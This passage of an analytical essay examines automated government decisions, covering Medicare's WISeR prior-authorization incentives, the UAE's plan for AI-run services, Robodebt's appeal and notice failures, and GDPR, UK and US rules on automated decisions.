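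Doctors were told to expect answers within 72 hours. Jeb Shepard of the Washington State Medical Association told Knowles that some patients had waited four weeks or more. The *Snapshot Report*, an openly hostile account of the programme from Senator Cantwell's office, also describes longer waits, based on data from 16 hospitals in Washington. Much of this evidence comes from opponents in one state, and Knowles calls the national results mixed.

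The payment method gives more reason for concern. CMS pays a company for a refusal if the request doesn't meet Medicare's criteria and nobody overturns the decision, and the amount depends on what Medicare normally spends on the treatment. National Law Review reports that CMS takes back the payment after a successful appeal, withholds it for up to a year if the doctor resubmits the request, and adjusts payments each year for quality.

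Taking back the payment removes the company's gain from a wrong refusal but doesn't make it lose anything. If a refusal earns v and the chance that someone overturns a wrong one is q, each wrong refusal still earns (1 − q)v on average. With a payment of $100 and a 20% chance of reversal (both invented), that is $80. To make wrong refusals unprofitable, CMS would need to add a fine F for each reversal, such that

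qF > (1 − q)v,

which here means more than $400. The quality adjustment might have that effect if it is large enough. None of this shows that the companies are refusing treatment wrongly, only that the clawback alone wouldn't deter them.

The chance of reversal may well be low. A doctor can resubmit the request, as Magnuson's did twice, but can appeal only after performing the treatment and billing for it (DLA Piper, 2026), at the risk of not being paid. If the patient goes without the treatment, no appeal is possible. DLA Piper also notes that an earlier Medicare audit programme paid its contractors a share of what they saved, which led to refusals and a large backlog of appeals.

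CMS has since reduced the burden on some doctors. Virtix Health's *July WISeR Updates* (2026) reports that doctors with an approval rate of at least 80% became eligible for a one-year exemption in June. Becker's *Where prior authorization stands* reports that insurers in three other parts of the American system refused 12%, 14% and 18% of requests. A doctor with any of those refusal rates would qualify for the exemption. WISeR's refusal rates may be higher, since it covers only treatments that CMS already suspects.

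The programme's future is uncertain. KFF's *Examining the Potential Impact of Medicare’s New WISeR Model* reports that a committee of the House of Representatives voted in September 2025 to block funding for the programme, but the final spending law did not include that measure.

### The United Arab Emirates' plan

In April 2026, the United Arab Emirates announced that AI agents would run half of its government services within two years. According to Ramos and Stojmenova Duh, the plan calls AI an "executive partner" that will make decisions, carry them out and improve over time without human intervention. The government says its guiding principle is that people come first. The appeal is that an agent could renew a permit in minutes at any hour, so people wouldn't have to take a morning off work to do it.

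Ramos and Stojmenova Duh call the plan reckless. They argue that one faulty agent can harm thousands of people before anyone notices, that nobody may be able to reconstruct a decision made in many steps, and that citizens will have to prove the machine wrong. They also object that the government will judge ministries by their speed of adoption.

Their examples are all accusations, refusals or cuts, such as the 20–50% cuts that algorithms in Arkansas and Idaho made to disabled people's home care. Half of a government's services could consist mostly of certificates and renewals, for which these dangers are much smaller. The target is worrying because it specifies a share of services, not a kind of decision, so a ministry running late can meet it by automating whatever is quickest. Two years is also short, because a small service may not make the roughly 30,000 decisions needed in that time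 to show that serious errors affect fewer than one in 10,000.

### Why appeals reveal few errors

Suppose an agency refuses 1,000 claims, 50 people appeal and 40 of them win. If the appeals are decided correctly, the number of wrong refusals could be from 40 to 990. The 80% success rate doesn't apply to the other 950 people, because those with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal. But many people with strong cases don't appeal, because they are ill, don't understand the letter or can't wait.

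The agency could find out by checking a random 100 of the 950 refusals that nobody appealed. If 20 were wrong, it could expect about 190 wrong refusals among the 950, and so about 230 in total, or 23% of all refusals.

A single appeal can still reveal a lot if it concerns a rule. When the Australian tribunal held that averaging couldn't prove one person's debt, its reasoning applied to everyone whose debt rested on averaging, but the department treated each ruling as an error in one case. The tribunal didn't publish its first-level decisions, so other claimants couldn't cite them. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme's *Report* (2023) recommends publishing the important decisions and having a system for bringing them to senior officials' attention. A stricter rule would make the agency stop using a method as soon as a tribunal rejected it, unless the agency appealed.

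### What notice and reasons add

Claimants often know things that the agency's records don't show, so a letter that explains a decision also lets them check it. If Robodebt's letters had included the sentence "we have assumed that you earned A$500 in every fortnight from July to June", anyone who had worked for only half the year would have seen the mistake at once. Instead, the agency first asked people to confirm a yearly total that was often correct, and its debt notices didn't explain the calculation.

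A reason helps only if the person can check it. A parent can't check "Your risk score was 0.83", and the Dutch officials were given little more than that themselves. The letter giving the reason also has to reach the person. If an agency writes to a five-year-old address and gets no reply, the silence isn't evidence about the person's income, so the agency should try to contact them another way before treating it as an answer. That takes staff time, which Robodebt was partly meant to save.

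The Royal Commission also recommends that departments explain in plain language where they use automation, and make the underlying rules available to experts. An outside expert could have found the fault in averaging by reading one page of rules, without seeing anyone's file.

### When judgement is part of the decision

Some public decisions have one right answer. If two officials calculate different benefits from the same payslips, they can't both be right, so software that removes the difference is an improvement. Other decisions require judgement. Australian law allowed the 10% penalty only if the person had no "reasonable excuse" for failing to declare income properly. Being in hospital that month is a good excuse, but moving house may or may not be. Robodebt at first added the penalty automatically when people didn't respond, so nobody considered whether they had an excuse.

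Developers could train a model on past decisions to predict whether an official would reject an excuse. A well-calibrated score of 90% would mean that officials reject nine out of ten such excuses, not that this excuse is unreasonable. The score would also reproduce any prejudice in the earlier decisions. Elliott (2025), in *Deploying AI in Uncertain Environments*, argues that uncertainty can be a valuable part of human judgement in public decisions, so reducing it isn't always desirable. That seems right where the law deliberately uses an open word like "reasonable", because the official has to listen to the person and justify the answer, but it isn't a good reason to be vague about matters of fact.

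### The case for automating

Officials can be very inconsistent. In *Refugee Roulette* (2007), Ramji-Nogales, Schoenholtz and Schrag found that one immigration judge in Miami granted asylum to 5% of Colombian applicants, while another in the same building granted it to 88%. Differences between the cases can hardly explain such a gap. Delay also does harm. A family that waits four months for a housing benefit may lose its home even if the official who finally opens the file decides correctly.

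Automation can also find people who are owed money and don't claim it. Estonia uses its birth register to offer family benefits to new parents, so they no longer have to apply. An agency that matches records to find overpayments could use the same records to find people it has underpaid.

One compromise is to let software approve claims but require a person to make every refusal. Suppose an office gets 10,000 claims. The software approves 8,000 and officials review the rest. At $20 a review, this saves $160,000. If 1% of the automatic approvals are wrong and each costs $1,000, the office loses $80,000 of that saving. If fraudsters learn which claims the software approves and the share of wrong approvals rises to 3%, the office loses $240,000, more than it saved, so it would need to check approvals at random.

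For most benefits, human review before a refusal is safer for claimants than automatic refusal, but it protects them less than it may seem to. WISeR already requires a clinician for refusals, and the Dutch model sent its high-risk cases to officials. In both systems, the reviewer sees a case that software has already marked as suspicious, which makes it harder to judge independently. Mixing in some cases that the software would have approved, without telling reviewers which, would reduce the mark's influence.

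A wrong approval can also hurt the recipient if the agency demands the money back years later. Automatic approval is therefore much safer if honest recipients can keep what the agency paid them by mistake. It is the wrong default for decisions that can endanger others, such as granting a gun licence.

### What the law requires

Article 22 of the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, the person has explicitly consented, or a law authorises the decision with suitable safeguards. In the first two cases, the person can still ask for human intervention and contest the decision. Public agencies usually rely on an authorising law, so whether a benefit claimant can insist on human intervention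 depends partly on that law's safeguards.

An agency might try to avoid Article 22 by having an official sign each decision. The EU's Court of Justice made that harder in December 2023, in a case about the German credit-rating company SCHUFA. It held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it to decide whether to lend. By the same reasoning, an agency that nearly always follows a risk score could fall under Article 22 even if an official formally decides. Whether it did would depend on how often officials depart from the score, so the agency would need to record that.

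Britain, by contrast, now generally allows significant automated decisions. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaces Article 22 in British law but keeps tighter limits on decisions that use sensitive data such as health or ethnicity. Organisations must tell people about the decision, let them comment on it and contest it, and provide human intervention if they ask. A decision counts as solely automated if no human had a *meaningful* part in it. The Act makes useful automation easier, but its safeguards mostly work after the decision, for people who know to use them. The people at greatest risk often don't, as the low response to Robodebt's letters shows.

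American federal agencies follow M-25-21, a White House memorandum of April 2025. It defines AI as "high-impact" if its output is a principal basis for a decision with a significant effect on someone's rights or safety. Agencies must test such systems before use, assess their impact, monitor them, train the people who oversee them, and offer a human review or appeal where appropriate. They had a year to comply or stop using the system, although senior officials can grant waivers. The memorandum wouldn't cover a state system like MiDAS, and it gives individuals no right to sue. WISeR seems to fit the definition, but CMS could argue that the clinician's judgement, not the AI's output, is the principal basis for a refusal.

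A right to a human would have helped some people caught by Robodebt, because an official could have called their employers to find out when they had worked, but it wouldn't have helped people whose official also had to use income averaging. To protect them, a court or regulator would have needed the power to suspend the rule for everyone as soon as the first successful challenge showed it was wrong.
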